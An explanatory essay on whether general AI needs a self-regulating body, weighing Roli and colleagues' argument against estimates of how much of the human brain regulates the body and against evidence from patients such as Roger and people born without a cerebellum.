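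People often find affordances that nobody designed. A car's engine block can serve as a tractor chassis or a paperweight, its cylinders can hold wine bottles, and its corners can crack coconuts. Roli and colleagues argue that nobody could list all such uses in advance, and that no logical rule leads from one to the next. For example, someone who knows that an engine block is heavy enough to hold down paper can't deduce from this that it can crack a coconut.

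Roli and colleagues argue that a program can work only with the categories and rules it started with, including those implicit in its training. It can combine them in an enormous number of ways, like a child with a box of Lego bricks. But a child who also has scissors and sticky tape can make parts that were never in the box, and they think a program can't do the equivalent.

They trace the difference to self-production. An organism has to keep rebuilding itself, so some things are good for it and others bad. That gives it goals, which determine what is relevant to it. Nothing matters to a program in this way, so it cannot tell which of countless facts about an engine block are worth noticing. In *Artificial Intelligence is Algorithmic Mimicry*, Jaeger (2023) similarly argues that living systems can set their own goals because they manufacture themselves.

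Roli and colleagues argue that giving the program a robot body would not help. They imagine a robot that must open a coconut and has only an engine block, which it has been using as a paperweight. Moving around at random might reveal that the block is hard and sharp, but the robot would have no basis for treating those properties as more relevant than the block's ability to slide left. If the solution takes several steps, there may be no sign of progress until the coconut breaks.

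The example depends on how little the robot knows. Roli and colleagues concede that a program could work out the answer if it knew that the engine block has hard, sharp corners, that such corners break brittle things and that coconuts are brittle. They say this wouldn't count as discovering a new use, because the answer was already implicit in what the program knew. But a person who cracks a coconut on an engine block presumably knows the same three facts, so by this standard the person wouldn't have discovered a new use either.

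Their point about lists has a similar problem. A short set of grammatical rules can produce English sentences that no one has spoken, even though nobody can list every sentence in advance. A program can likewise describe objects by their shape and material instead of by their usual purpose. Such a program would treat cutting a Lego brick in half as another change of shape. Roli and colleagues could reply that shape and material are also categories the program started with. But people start with a limited set of senses too, and this hasn't stopped them from finding new uses for things.

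Roli and colleagues also say that an AI system's outputs depend entirely on its inputs, and that none of its actions arise from its own history. *Thoughts on paper How Organisms Come to Know the World* replies that a language model's history is stored in the billions of numbers adjusted during training and in the text it is currently processing. This is a good answer to the claim about history, but it doesn't show that anything matters to the model.

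The claim about goals is harder to assess. Roli and colleagues point out that designers choose what a learning system tries to maximise. But people did not choose hunger or curiosity either. These drives evolved, and people developed more particular goals, such as opening a coconut, to satisfy them. A machine could also set smaller goals in pursuit of one its designers gave it. Roli and colleagues would say that the original goal was never the machine's own. That may be true, but they need to show that having a goal that is not its own would make the machine less capable.

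Mathematics is one of their examples of thinking that algorithms cannot capture. They quote Andrew Wiles, who compared proving Fermat's Last Theorem to stumbling around a series of dark rooms until he found each light switch, and they say that such insights are not algorithmic. Language models running on ordinary computers have since become excellent at very hard mathematics, so either these problems do not require such insight or algorithms can produce it.

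### Human-level ability by other means

Roli and colleagues consider the objection that there may be no experiment that can distinguish a true agent from a sophisticated program that imitates one. They call it serious and accept that, if it is right, their argument may have no practical importance. They reply that their theory explains more about organisms, including how they repair themselves.

The need to regulate a living body may be a good reason to think that organisms and programs differ, but it counts against a program being generally intelligent only if the definition of AGI specifies how a system must work inside. A program that imitated a capable person in every situation would be an AGI by any definition based on abilities, even if it didn't work the way a human does.

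The imitation would not have to be perfect, either. Roli and colleagues say that no formal model will ever capture everything an organism might do, although researchers can always extend a model to cover something it missed. They compare this with number theory, which Gödel proved incomplete but which mathematicians can still use because relevant exceptions are very rare. People have gaps in their abilities too, and a machine whose gaps were as rare as those exceptions could still match a person at almost everything.

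The same reply applies to anyone who uses Barrett's work to argue that AGI needs a body. A language model has never been hungry, but it can classify a dandelion as food if someone mentions a salad. It learned to do this from the writing of people who get hungry.

People who think that AGI needs something like a living body disagree about how much of one it needs. A robot that managed its own battery, temperature and repairs would regulate itself in roughly the way Barrett describes. Seth accepts that robots could have real, non-biological homeostasis and allostasis, but says they would not produce themselves as cells do. Roli and colleagues require self-production, and suggest that engineers might achieve it by building robots out of living cells. Biologists have already made simple versions, such as the "anthrobots" Seth describes. These are clusters of human windpipe cells that organise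 themselves and move around, although such cells normally stay in place.

If self-production is necessary for general intelligence, there should be some useful ability that machines that don't produce themselves cannot acquire. Roli and colleagues suggest improvising with unfamiliar objects. The coffee test includes a simple version of this because some of the equipment may be missing. A robot that found no coffee filters and used a clean handkerchief instead, without any training on that substitution, would be doing what they say only organisms can do.

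## How much of the brain regulates the body

How much of the brain regulates the body depends on what one counts. The brainstem, hypothalamus and neighbouring regions contain under 1% of the brain's neurons but make up about 8% of its mass, and they have a greater variety of neurons than the cortex. Parts of the cortex also help regulate the body while doing other work, and counting only the smaller regions leaves them out.

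Researchers made most of these measurements for other purposes, such as comparing humans with other primates. Each needs some interpretation before it can be applied to bodily regulation.

### Neurons and mass

Writers on the brain used to say it had 100 billion neurons and ten times as many glial cells, which support the neurons. Scientific American's *Know Your Neurons* reports finding no published study that directly supports the ten-to-one ratio for the whole brain.

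Neurons are hard to count because some brain regions are much more densely packed than others. *All brains are made of this* describes how the neuroscientist Suzana Herculano-Houzel and her colleagues avoid this problem. They break up each region in a detergent solution that opens the cells but leaves their nuclei whole, and collect the nuclei in a known volume of liquid. They then count the nuclei in a small sample and multiply to estimate the total. A stain for a protein found in neurons shows which nuclei came from neurons.

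Azevedo, Carvalho and colleagues (2009) used this method in *Equal numbers of neuronal and nonneuronal cells* and found an average of 86 billion neurons and 85 billion other cells in the adult male brain. The cerebral cortex, including the white matter beneath it, makes up 82% of the brain's mass but has only 19% of its neurons, about 16 billion. The cerebellum has 69 billion neurons, or 80% of the total, in 10% of the mass, according to the same study's figures in BioNumbers, a Harvard database of biological quantities. The rest of the brain has about 8% of the mass and 0.8% of the neurons, or roughly 700 million.

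"Everything else" in these studies consists of the brainstem, the striatum and the diencephalon, so it includes more than the regions that regulate the body. The striatum, deep in the cerebrum, helps animals learn which actions lead to rewards. The diencephalon contains the hypothalamus, but also the much larger thalamus, which passes signals from the senses to the cortex. The brainstem and hypothalamus together must therefore have less than 0.8% of the brain's neurons and less than 8% of its mass.

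The two percentages differ tenfold because mass includes much more than neurons. For example, long fibres running through the brainstem to and from the spinal cord add to its mass but not to its neuron count. The cerebellum's neurons are also tiny. On average, the remainder has about 80 times as much tissue per neuron as the cerebellum.

Counting the cerebellum as serving the body raises the share of the brain's neurons that do so from under 1% to 81%, but raises the share of its mass only from 8% to 18%. The cerebellum is best known for coordinating movement, so the 81% figure can't support a claim about bodily regulation. Zhang and colleagues think the cerebellum probably also contributes to allostasis and interoception, but they did not map its role.

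A raw neuron count can be misleading. *The elephant brain in numbers* (Herculano-Houzel et al., 2014) reported 257 billion neurons in an African elephant's brain, three times the human total. But 97.5% of them were in the cerebellum, perhaps because of the elephant's specialised ways of sensing and moving. Outside the cerebellum, the elephant had about 6 billion neurons, compared with about 17 billion in a person.

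The human figures come from only four brains, and Scientific American noted that some researchers had reservations about the method. *The uniqueness of the human brain* lists three other studies of the cortex, with averages of 10, 16.5 and 21 billion neurons, and in each study some people had at least twice as many as others. If the counts for the cerebellum and the remainder are right, the remainder's share stays between 0.7% and 0.9% whichever average is correct for the cortex, because the cerebellum's 69 billion neurons make up most of the total.

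### Volume and the two subsystems

These anatomical categories group regions by position. Steven Byrnes, an AI safety researcher, instead divides the brain by whether a region has to learn its function. His learning subsystem includes the cortex, hippocampus, amygdala, striatum and cerebellum, whose output is useless at first and improves with experience. The steering subsystem, mainly the hypothalamus and brainstem, has circuits that the genes specify, so they work without such learning. Byrnes estimates that the steering subsystem takes up less than 10% of the brain's volume.

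Mice show why an animal might need an innate visual detector as well as a visual cortex that learns. A dark shape expanding overhead is often a bird of prey, and a mouse that had to learn this from experience might be killed before it did. The visual cortex learns to recognise patterns, but genes can't specify in advance which of its neurons will come to represent birds, so they can't wire those neurons to an escape response. Mice apparently have a separate detector in the brainstem, connected directly to a circuit that makes them run.

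Byrnes's steering subsystem does more than control bodily functions such as digestion and blood pressure. It also handles escaping from a bird, and Byrnes also puts the drives behind curiosity, affection and guilt there. Its volume is therefore larger than that of the innate circuits that regulate the body. But it leaves out whatever the cortex does for the body, so "under 10%" is neither a maximum nor a minimum for regulation as a whole.

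The division also varies between species. According to figures Byrnes cites, the telencephalon, which is mostly cortex and striatum, makes up 87% of the brain's volume in humans, 79% in chimpanzees, 51% in chickens and 22% in frogs. A frog, like a person, has to breathe, digest and keep its heart beating. The rest of the brain takes up a small share in humans largely because the telencephalon has grown so much, so that share is a poor measure of how demanding it is to run a human body.

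### Kinds of neuron

A brain region's size is a poor guide to how complicated it is. *Cellular Scaling Laws in the Mammalian Brain* (Chen and Macosko, 2026) instead compares the variety of cell types in each region, using recent atlases of the mouse brain. These atlases group millions of individual cells into types by which genes are active in them. They show the greatest variety in the brainstem, hypothalamus, thalamus and pallidum, a small region deep in the cerebrum. Neuroscientists had expected the cortex to have the most types, since it does the most sophisticated thinking.

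The cortex, striatum and cerebellum are largely repetitive. The areas of cortex that handle faces, music and arithmetic use much the same types of neuron, arranged in similar units. In the brainstem and hypothalamus, most of the small clusters of neurons have their own cell types.

Chen and Macosko adopt the learning and steering division, which they credit to Byrnes, to explain this. A learning region can improve by adding more copies of the same unit, much as engineers make a neural network more capable by adding more of the same components. A steering region needs a new circuit for each new job. They describe the difference with a power law:

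$$T = cN^k$$

Here $N$ is the number of neurons in a region, $T$ is the number of types and $c$ is a constant. The exponent $k$ is below 1 for the learning subsystem and above 1 for the steering subsystem. With illustrative exponents, doubling the neurons would increase the number of types by about 15% if $k$ were 0.2 and almost triple it if $k$ were 1.5.

Swallowing is one example of a job that needs its own circuit. A group of neurons in the brainstem has to activate dozens of muscles in the right order and coordinate them with breathing so that food doesn't enter the airway. It also receives information about what is in the mouth and stomach. Hundreds of other innate behaviours need such circuits. Experimenters have made rodents thirsty, itchy or nauseous by stimulating particular groups of cells.

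Some of these groups contain only a few thousand neurons. Chen and Macosko estimate that a disease could cause symptoms by destroying a few hundred of these neurons, a loss too small for conventional counting methods to detect. Regions with under 1% of the brain's neurons can therefore be essential to an animal.

The number of cell types in a region is better evidence of how much evolution had to specify than of how much information the region processes. If Chen and Macosko are right, the tissue that runs the body is small but needed detailed specification, much as a hospital needs more architectural drawings than a much larger block of identical flats.

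In their account, the steering subsystem also gives the learning subsystem its goals, and some goals are much simpler to specify than others. AlphaZero, a program that became superhuman at chess by playing against itself, received a reward of +1 for winning and −1 for losing. An animal needs a long list of likes and dislikes because it has to avoid poison, cold, injury and other dangers to survive. A machine with a different purpose might manage with a shorter list.

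The evidence that these regions contain many cell types is stronger than the evidence for this explanation. The number of types depends partly on how finely researchers group the cells, and the variety could partly reflect how the regions develop in the embryo. The neuron and cell-type counts also come from mice, so they can't give a percentage for people.

### Body size

Another approach is to ask how large a brain a mammal of human size would normally have, and to treat that as the part needed to run the body. The neuroscientist Harry Jerison proposed a widely used formula for this:

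$$E = 0.12 \times P^{2/3}$$

$P$ is the animal's body mass and $E$ is its expected brain mass, both in grams. The exponent of 2/3 also relates an animal's surface area to its mass. An animal with the same shape as another but eight times the mass has four times the surface area, and the formula predicts four times the brain mass.

For a 65 kg (65,000 g) person, the expected brain mass is 0.12 × 65,000^(2/3), or about 194 g. A real human brain weighs about 1,350 g, seven times as much. If 194 g were enough to run the body, that would take up 14% of the brain and leave 86% for everything else.

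But the formula describes an average mammal, which uses its brain to find food, avoid predators and often raise young, as well as to regulate its body. The average also can't be a minimum, because many mammals fall below it. The formula predicts a brain of about 1 g for a 25 g mouse, but a real mouse regulates its body with a brain less than half that weight.

The subtraction also gives strange results for individuals. If a 65 kg adult doubled in weight, the expected brain mass would rise to 308 g and the supposed bodily share would rise from 14% to 23%, although the brain itself might not have changed.

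Herculano-Houzel (2009) argues in *The Human Brain in Numbers* that the absolute number of neurons is a better guide to cognitive ability than brain size relative to the body. Primates fit more neurons into a given mass of brain than rodents do, so brains of equal mass can have different numbers of neurons. She describes the human brain as an ordinary primate brain on a larger scale, whereas scientists have long treated it as exceptional, partly because it is so large for the human body.

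That objection undermines the 14% figure without replacing it. The closest substitute is the ratio of neurons in the cortex to those in the brainstem, diencephalon and striatum, which is about 23 to 1 in people. A later paper from the same group, *Brain scaling in mammalian evolution*, found that the human ratio is as expected for a primate, and that some other primates have higher ratios. Humans have more neurons than any other primate, but they don't seem to owe their intelligence to having an unusually small share of them in the regions that include the body's main control centres.

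### Energy

The brain makes up about 2% of the body's weight but uses 20% of its energy at rest, according to *The metabolic costs of cognition* (Jamadar, Behler and colleagues, 2025). The 20% covers everything the brain does, so it doesn't show how much energy the brain uses to regulate the body.

According to the review, a demanding mental task raises the brain's energy use by only about 5%. The brain runs on about 17 watts, so concentrating hard takes less than one extra watt and raises the whole body's energy use by about 1%.

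Researchers estimate the brain's energy use by injecting people with a radioactive form of glucose, the brain's main fuel. Cells take it up like ordinary glucose but can't finish breaking it down, so it builds up most where cells use the most fuel, and a scanner detects it. Researchers often combine this with functional magnetic resonance imaging (fMRI), which tracks changes in blood oxygen. Both methods measure neurons' energy use only indirectly, but they show reasonably well where it rises or falls.

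The other 95% covers more than keeping the body alive, because people lying in a scanner without a task still see, hear, remember and make plans. The experiments compare them with people doing a task, so anything the brain does in both conditions cancels out.

A large part of the brain's background energy use goes to communication between neurons. In grey matter, which contains the neurons' cell bodies and most of their synapses, signalling uses about 70% of the energy, including 49% for signalling across synapses. The remaining 30% or so keeps the cells in working order, mainly by maintaining the voltage that a neuron needs before it can fire. In white matter, which consists mostly of long connecting fibres, this kind of upkeep uses 82%. Neurons need upkeep whether they help to store memories or control breathing.

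Jamadar and her colleagues report that brain networks for attention, working memory and decision-making use more energy than those for sensation and movement, even when a person has no task to do. Signalling in the parts of the cortex that expanded most during human evolution can use up to 67% more energy than signalling in older sensorimotor areas. Some of the brain's background activity may help people start thinking quickly. Theoretical work suggests that a much quieter brain would save energy but respond slowly when a task began.

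Some local changes are also larger than the overall 5%. When someone starts a task, energy use rises in the regions the task needs and falls, relative to other regions, in those that are busy when the mind wanders. A small change in total energy use can therefore accompany a large change in what the brain is doing.

The word "homeostatic" adds to the confusion. Jamadar and colleagues write that the brain uses most of its energy for homeostatic processes and for activity unrelated to the immediate task, such as strengthening memories. By homeostasis they mostly mean keeping the brain's own cells healthy and supplied with fuel. A reader who takes it to mean controlling temperature or blood pressure will think that regulating the body takes a much larger share of the brain's energy than the measurements support.

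### The network that regulates the body

Regulating the body is a function, and brain regions beyond the brainstem may also contribute to it. In *Evidence for a large-scale brain system supporting allostasis and interoception in humans*, Kleckner, Zhang and colleagues (2017) looked for all the regions that take part.

They began with earlier studies of macaques, in which researchers had injected tracers to follow fibres from one region to another. These studies showed that parts of the cortex connect directly to the hypothalamus and to brainstem centres that control the internal organs. The main cortical areas with these connections are in the cingulate cortex, on the inner surface of each hemisphere, and the insula, a fold hidden beneath the side of the brain.

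Kleckner and his colleagues then looked for matching connections in people. They used fMRI scans of 280 volunteers at rest and checked the results in another 270. If the signals from two regions rise and fall together, researchers treat the regions as functionally connected. The team found 92% of the connections that the animal studies predicted.

The regions formed two well-known, overlapping networks. The default mode network is active when people remember the past, imagine the future or think about other people. The salience network is involved in pain, attention and noticing errors. Kleckner and his colleagues concluded that one system helps regulate the body and also supports a wide range of mental functions, including memory, emotion and decision-making.

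They also tested whether the connections were related to what people feel. A third group of 41 people looked at 90 emotive photographs while the researchers measured how much they sweated, a sign of bodily arousal, and asked how aroused they felt. The two measures agreed more closely in people with a stronger connection between a part of the insula that receives signals from the body and a part of the cingulate cortex that helps to control the body.

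Neuroskeptic found that last result interesting but limited, since it concerned only two regions. The blogger objected mainly to the name "allostatic–interoceptive system", because some parts of a network may regulate the body without that being the purpose of the whole network. The entire brain is interconnected, so by the same reasoning one could call it a network for controlling the left thumb.

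Kleckner and Barrett, the paper's senior author, replied that they had never claimed regulation was the network's only or even primary function. They had claimed that these regions appear to regulate the body all the time, whatever else they are doing. This answers the complaint about the name, but it also means that nobody can cite the network's size as the share of the brain devoted to the body, because the same regions also serve other functions.

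Zhang and colleagues, who include several members of the original team, later mapped the system in more detail. They scanned 90 people for half an hour each, using a stronger magnet to show small brainstem centres. Their results matched more than 96% of the connections known from animals. They also found links to regions that textbooks describe as having other functions, such as the part of the thalamus that relays signals from the eyes. The hippocampus, best known for its role in memory, is part of the system too, and it helps control feeding in animals.

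The analysis of those scans used a lenient statistical threshold. To check that the results were stable, the researchers repeated it 1,000 times, each time with a different 80% of the participants. This shows that a few unusual people did not produce the results, but the groups overlapped so much that the check is a weak safeguard against chance findings. The researchers also didn't compare the strength of the connections with direct measures of how the brain responds to the body, such as its response to each heartbeat.

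Other evidence links the networks to the body more directly than a connection between two brain regions does. *Allostasis as a core feature of hierarchical gradients in the human brain* cites findings that activity in both networks varies with the heart's activity at rest, and that tasks that challenge the control of heart rate and blood pressure activate their cortical regions. But fMRI depends on blood flow, which the heart and lungs can alter without any change in neural activity, so researchers have to remove those effects carefully.

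Rats seem to have a similar arrangement. *Interoception network in the rat brain* describes a single network that links the brainstem and hypothalamus with the insula, the cingulate cortex and parts of the sensorimotor cortex. It proposes that a signal from an organ quickly spreads through the whole network, and that a thought or emotion can enter the network through the cortex and affect the organs.

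Many regions in the human system for regulating the body are also hubs, with unusually dense connections to the rest of the brain. Jamadar and her colleagues found that hubs use more energy than other regions. This makes it even harder to divide the brain's energy use between regulating the body and other functions, because the same hub may be adjusting the heart rate and combining information for a decision.

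These findings show that regulation and thinking share regions, but not that they share neurons. Even in the more detailed scans, each measured point was a cube about a millimetre across, large enough to hold tens of thousands of neurons. Some of those neurons could help regulate the heart while others help recall a name. The idea that the same neurons do both jobs at once is still a hypothesis, which Kleckner and his colleagues presented for future research.

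### Claims that most of the brain serves the body

Some scientists say that running the body is most of what the brain does. Jordan Theriault, a neuroscientist at Northeastern University and one of Zhang's co-authors, says in Quanta Magazine's *How Much Energy Does It Take To Think?* that the brain's energy is "mostly spent on managing your body". The Affective Science Lab's *Allostasis, Interoception and Metabolism* page lists him as first author of a paper that places allostasis "at the core of the brain".

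The claim therefore comes from the same research on allostasis. It is broad, because Theriault's description of what the energy is used for also includes "navigating a complicated external environment", which would cover much of perception and behaviour. He speculates that most of the brain's background energy goes on prediction, because the brain needs a model of the world to prepare the body for what comes next. But people also use a model of the world to hold a conversation or plan a journey. According to the same article, researchers don't know precisely how the background energy is divided.

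The claim that 90% of the brain regulates the body has no clear origin. The figure could be rounded from 95%, the share of the brain's energy that it uses whether or not a person is doing a task. Byrnes's estimate also includes a figure of 90%, but for the part of the brain that learns, which is almost the opposite of the part that runs the body.

According to *10% Myth, 1% Fact?* (Zimmer, 2003), the well-known myth that people use only 10% of their brains grew out of a misreading of research from the 1930s. Neurologists found that only about 10% of the cortex became active when people sensed things or moved, and they called the rest "silent cortex". That part becomes active when people make decisions or recall memories, but popular accounts described it as unused. Taken at face value, the original finding would mean that most of the cortex is not occupied with sensing and moving.

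Zimmer also describes an estimate by the neuroscientist Peter Lennie that only about 1% of the neurons in the cortex can be active at once, because firing uses so much energy. This doesn't mean that the other 99% are unused or that they regulate the body.

### The measures compared

The table shows each measure's result and why no single measure gives the share of the brain that regulates the body. The shares for the remainder, the totals that include the cerebellum, and the 14% for body size were calculated from the published figures.

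| Measure | What it covers | Result | Main difficulty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neurons | Brainstem, diencephalon and striatum | 0.8% of the brain's neurons | Includes regions with other jobs and omits the cortex |
| Neurons, with the cerebellum | The same regions plus the cerebellum | 81% | Counts movement as regulation |
| Mass | Brainstem, diencephalon and striatum | 8% of the brain's mass, or 18% with the cerebellum | Includes fibres that only pass through |
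| Volume | Byrnes's steering subsystem | Under 10% | Includes curiosity and social drives, and omits the cortex |
| Kinds of neuron | Variety in each region of the mouse brain | Greatest in the brainstem, hypothalamus, thalamus and pallidum | Reflects variety rather than size, and comes from mice |
| Body size | Jerison's expected brain mass as a share of the real one | 14% | Describes an average mammal, not the minimum needed to run a body |
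| Energy at rest | The brain's share of the body's energy use | 20% | Shows what the body spends on the brain |
| Energy during a task | Increase over rest | About 5% | The background cost includes thinking, signalling and cell upkeep |
| Function | Regions that take part in allostasis and interoception | Much of the default mode and salience networks, plus deeper regions | The same regions serve memory, emotion and decisions |

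## Whether human thinking can be separated from bodily regulation

If human thinking depends on bodily regulation, people who lose the body's signals, or the brain regions that handle them, should think less well.

The body's signals reach the brain through the spinal cord, through the vagus nerve, which runs from the heart, lungs and gut to the brainstem, and through hormones in the blood. Nobody could lose all of these routes and survive, so each group of patients tests only part of the claim.

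### People born without a cerebellum

The cerebellum contains about 80% of the brain's neurons, and people who say that most of the brain runs the body often count it as part of that majority. Their claim would be stronger if someone without a cerebellum could think normally.

*Two Curious Cases of Complete Cerebellar Agenesis* (Leck and Pickett, 2021) describes a 55-year-old accountant who saw doctors about back pain. Scans showed fluid where her cerebellum should have been. Doctors had diagnosed cerebral palsy when she was two, and she had broken bones in falls throughout her life. The other patient, a 70-year-old retired mechanic, had similar trouble with balance and very slurred speech. The paper reports no intelligence tests for either patient, so the best evidence of the woman's ability is her job.

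Other people without a cerebellum have had more difficulty. *Clinical and MRI findings of cerebellar agenesis in two living adult patients* (2016) describes a 61-year-old man with moderate intellectual disability and a 26-year-old woman with mild intellectual disability. ScienceAlert's *This woman lived 24 years without knowing she was missing her entire cerebellum* quotes a report on a Chinese woman who first stood unaided at four, spoke intelligibly at six and walked at seven. *Learning to live without the cerebellum* (2015) describes a 48-year-old man who had severe delays in movement, thinking and emotional development as a child but improved over the years.

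*Small but Mighty*, a review of misconceptions about the cerebellum, calls it a "neuromyth" that people can think normally without one. In every well-studied case, the person had some cognitive impairment as well as trouble with movement. Missed schooling may explain part of the cognitive impairment, since the mechanic's mother took him out of school after the fifth grade and the Chinese woman never went. Some patients also have other abnormalities. A girl described in *Cerebellar Agenesis and Bilateral Polimicrogyria Associated with Rare Variants*, whose abilities declined between the ages of 5 and 15, also had a malformed cortex.

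The accountant's case shows that a person can do skilled mental work without most of the usual neurons. The other cases suggest that the missing neurons normally help with thinking, so subtracting the whole cerebellum as if it served only the body would be a mistake. These cases reveal little about bodily regulation, because the cerebellum is not the brain's main centre for controlling the organs.

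### Paralysis and lost sensation

An injury high in the spinal cord stops movement and sensation below the neck. It also interrupts the brain's control of the nerves that speed up the heart and narrow the blood vessels. People with such injuries can usually still reason, remember and hold a conversation. On average they do somewhat worse on cognitive tests than uninjured people, but many also hit their heads when they were injured, and low blood pressure and disturbed sleep can impair thinking too. Their vagus nerve still connects the brain to the heart, lungs and gut.

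Locked-in syndrome, which usually follows a stroke in the front of the brainstem, leaves people awake but unable to move anything except their eyes and eyelids. Jean-Dominique Bauby, a French magazine editor, dictated his memoir *The Diving Bell and the Butterfly* by blinking when an assistant reached the right letter of the alphabet. In 2008, Caroline Schnakers and her colleagues tested memory, attention and reasoning in ten people with the syndrome, who answered with eye movements. Patients with damage only to the brainstem did about as well as healthy volunteers, while those with damage elsewhere in the brain had more problems.

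Locked-in syndrome removes almost all movement but much less of the body's regulation. The stroke typically spares the circuits that control the heart, and many patients can still feel their bodies. Their test results therefore count against the idea that thinking requires the ability to move, but are weaker evidence on whether it requires bodily signals.

### Roger

In 1980, a herpes virus infected the brain of a 28-year-old man known as Roger and destroyed much of the cortex that regulates the body. In *Preserved Self-Awareness following Extensive Bilateral Brain Damage to the Insula, Anterior Cingulate*, Philippi, Feinstein and colleagues (2012) estimated that he had lost about 90% of his insula and 99% of his anterior cingulate cortex. These are two of the main cortical areas in the system that Kleckner and colleagues mapped. Small pieces of the insula remained on the left side, but scans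 showed no sign that they were working normally with the rest of the brain.

Roger's IQ was 115 a year after the infection and 106 in 1999, when he took a newer version of the test. The change of test is enough to explain the drop. He scored at the 86th percentile for reasoning about visual patterns, the 70th for working memory and the 18th for processing speed. He did badly on the Tower of Hanoi, a puzzle about moving discs between pegs, but normally on a similar puzzle.

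Some neuroscientists had proposed that the insula was essential for self-awareness, so Philippi and colleagues tested Roger for that too. They secretly put black eye shadow on his nose and brought him to a mirror 15 minutes later. He wiped it off and said, "I wonder how that got there?" He also correctly judged whether he appeared in each of 32 photographs, although he recognised himself in only half of the pictures when the researchers cropped them to show only his face. Like other people, he felt more ticklish when someone else tickled him than when he tickled himself. Feinstein, Khalsa and colleagues (2015), in *Preserved emotional awareness of pain in a patient with extensive bilateral damage*, found that he still experienced pain as unpleasant.

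Roger could not taste or smell, and he would eat until he was sick because he never seemed to feel full. He remembered almost nothing that had happened since 1980 and could not live alone or hold a job. The infection had also destroyed his hippocampus on both sides, which is enough to explain the amnesia. The amnesia probably contributed to the overeating because he forgot what he had eaten.

His case is strong evidence that an adult can reason well without most of the insula and anterior cingulate cortex. Barrett's claim that every thought includes data about the body could still be true, because the data may have reached him another way. The infection largely spared his brainstem, hypothalamus and thalamus, and Philippi and colleagues suggest that self-awareness depends on interactions among several regions, including the brainstem.

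### Normal intelligence and bad decisions

The best evidence that reasoning needs the body comes from people with damage to the ventromedial prefrontal cortex, on the underside and inner surface of the frontal lobes. Damasio described a patient he called Elliot, who had a tumour removed from this area. Elliot still scored above average on intelligence tests and could list the likely consequences of an action. But he lost his job, ruined himself in a business venture, and could spend an afternoon wondering whether to sort his papers by date or by size.

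Damasio's explanation is the *somatic marker hypothesis*. Suppose a man loses money on a risky investment, and his heart pounds and his stomach tightens. His brain associates that reaction with similar investments. When someone offers him another one, his brain produces the reaction again, and the bad feeling discourages him before he has worked through the figures. Damasio thought damage like Elliot's breaks the link between the situation and the reaction, so such a person can still analyse the options but has no feeling to guide the choice.

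*Emotion, Motivation, Reasoning, and How Their Brain Systems Are Related*, by the neuroscientist Edmund Rolls, describes Damasio's hypothesis as a weaker version of a nineteenth-century theory by William James and Carl Lange. James and Lange held that an emotion is the feeling of a change in the body, so people feel afraid because their hearts are racing. Damasio claimed only that such changes normally help people choose. Rolls quotes Damasio's example of a squirrel that saw a cat, "was jolted by the body state, and ran".

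Antoine Bechara, Damasio and their colleagues developed the Iowa gambling task to study this kind of decision. The player chooses 100 cards, one at a time, from four decks without being told how the decks differ. Every card wins some play money, and some cards also carry a penalty. Two of the decks pay $100 a card, but their penalties total $1,250 for every ten cards, so the player loses $250 per ten cards. The other two pay $50 a card, with penalties of $250 for every ten cards, so the player gains $250.

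Healthy players usually begin with the decks that pay $100 and gradually move to the others. Patients with ventromedial damage tend to stay with the losing decks. In 1997, Bechara and his colleagues measured how much ten healthy people and six patients sweated as they played. Before the healthy players could explain what was wrong with the losing decks, they had begun to avoid them and to sweat more when about to choose from them. The patients did not develop this sweating response. Three of them eventually worked out which decks were bad but kept choosing from them.

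This result looked like evidence that the body can guide a decision before a person consciously understands it. In 2004, Tiago Maia and James McClelland challenged that interpretation. Bechara and his colleagues had asked players broad questions about what they knew and felt. Maia and McClelland asked healthy players to rate each deck, estimate its winnings and losses, and say which deck they would choose. Players who were choosing well could nearly always give good reasons for their choices. They didn't need an unconscious signal from the body, and the sweating could have been a reaction to a risk they already knew about.

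Maia and McClelland's finding removes the main reason for thinking that bodily signals guide people toward better choices before they know which choices are better. But it doesn't show that feelings play no part in choosing, and it doesn't explain the patients who chose badly despite knowing which choices were better. Bechara and Damasio replied that somatic markers, conscious or not, could help people decide.

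Another possible explanation for the patients' choices is that they had trouble abandoning a preference they had already learned. The penalties in the losing decks don't appear at first, so players learn to like those decks and then have to change their minds. When Lesley Fellows and Martha Farah rearranged the cards so that the penalties came early, patients with ventromedial damage did as well as healthy people.

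### Decisions without bodily feedback

If bodily reactions guide decisions, people whose bodies react very little should do badly at the gambling task. Researchers can test this in people with pure autonomic failure. In this disease, which usually begins in middle age or later, the nerves that control the heart, blood vessels and sweat glands degenerate, so the body can no longer react normally to a threat or a loss.

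Hugo Critchley and his colleagues tested such patients in *Social and motivational functioning is not critically dependent on feedback* (2004). The patients did as well as healthy people on the gambling task, and they could recognise emotions in faces and work out what other people were thinking. They did worse only on a test of attributing emotions, a result that the researchers thought needed further validation. In 2001, Nicola North and Ronan O'Carroll also found that people with high spinal injuries did about as well on the gambling task as people without them.

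Facial paralysis also tests whether feelings depend on bodily feedback. *Applying Evolutionary Thinking to the Study of Emotion* cites evidence that people with Möbius syndrome, who are born with paralysed faces, feel and recognise emotions normally. Bodily feedback may make a feeling stronger without being necessary for it.

Damasio's hypothesis can accommodate these results because it holds that the brain can skip the body and imitate its reaction internally, in what he calls an "as if" loop. The brains of Critchley's patients could have learned to do this from decades of ordinary bodily reactions.

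The "as if" loop makes the hypothesis harder to refute but weakens the case that a machine needs a body. If a brain can make good decisions using simulated bodily reactions, a program might be able to do the same. An internal signal that marks an option as bad also closely resembles the value that many learning programs already assign to an action with a poor predicted outcome.

Autonomic failure sometimes comes with cognitive problems. In a pilot study of 14 patients with the pure form, six had some impairment, most often in speed and attention or in planning and control. Some of these patients may have had a disease that was also beginning to affect the brain. According to *Quality of life and disability in pure autonomic failure* (2025), between 24% and 34% of people with the diagnosis develop such a disease over four to ten years.

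Low blood pressure is another possible cause. *Potential Interactions between the Autonomic Nervous System and Higher Level Functions* notes that these patients' thinking worsens when their blood pressure drops sharply. This shows that the brain needs a steady blood supply, but not that thinking uses information about the body. A computer also fails when its power drops, even if none of its programs monitor the voltage.

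### What the patients cannot show

All these people still had enough of the brainstem and hypothalamus to keep them alive. Machines can take over some bodily regulation. Someone with an injury at the very top of the spinal cord may need a ventilator to breathe and can still think clearly. But no one has had their intelligence tested after losing all bodily regulation.

Most of the patients also grew up with ordinary bodies. Roger was 28 when he fell ill, and people with pure autonomic failure are usually older when their symptoms begin. A child might need hunger, comfort and pain to learn about the world, even if an adult who has already learned about it can reason without them.

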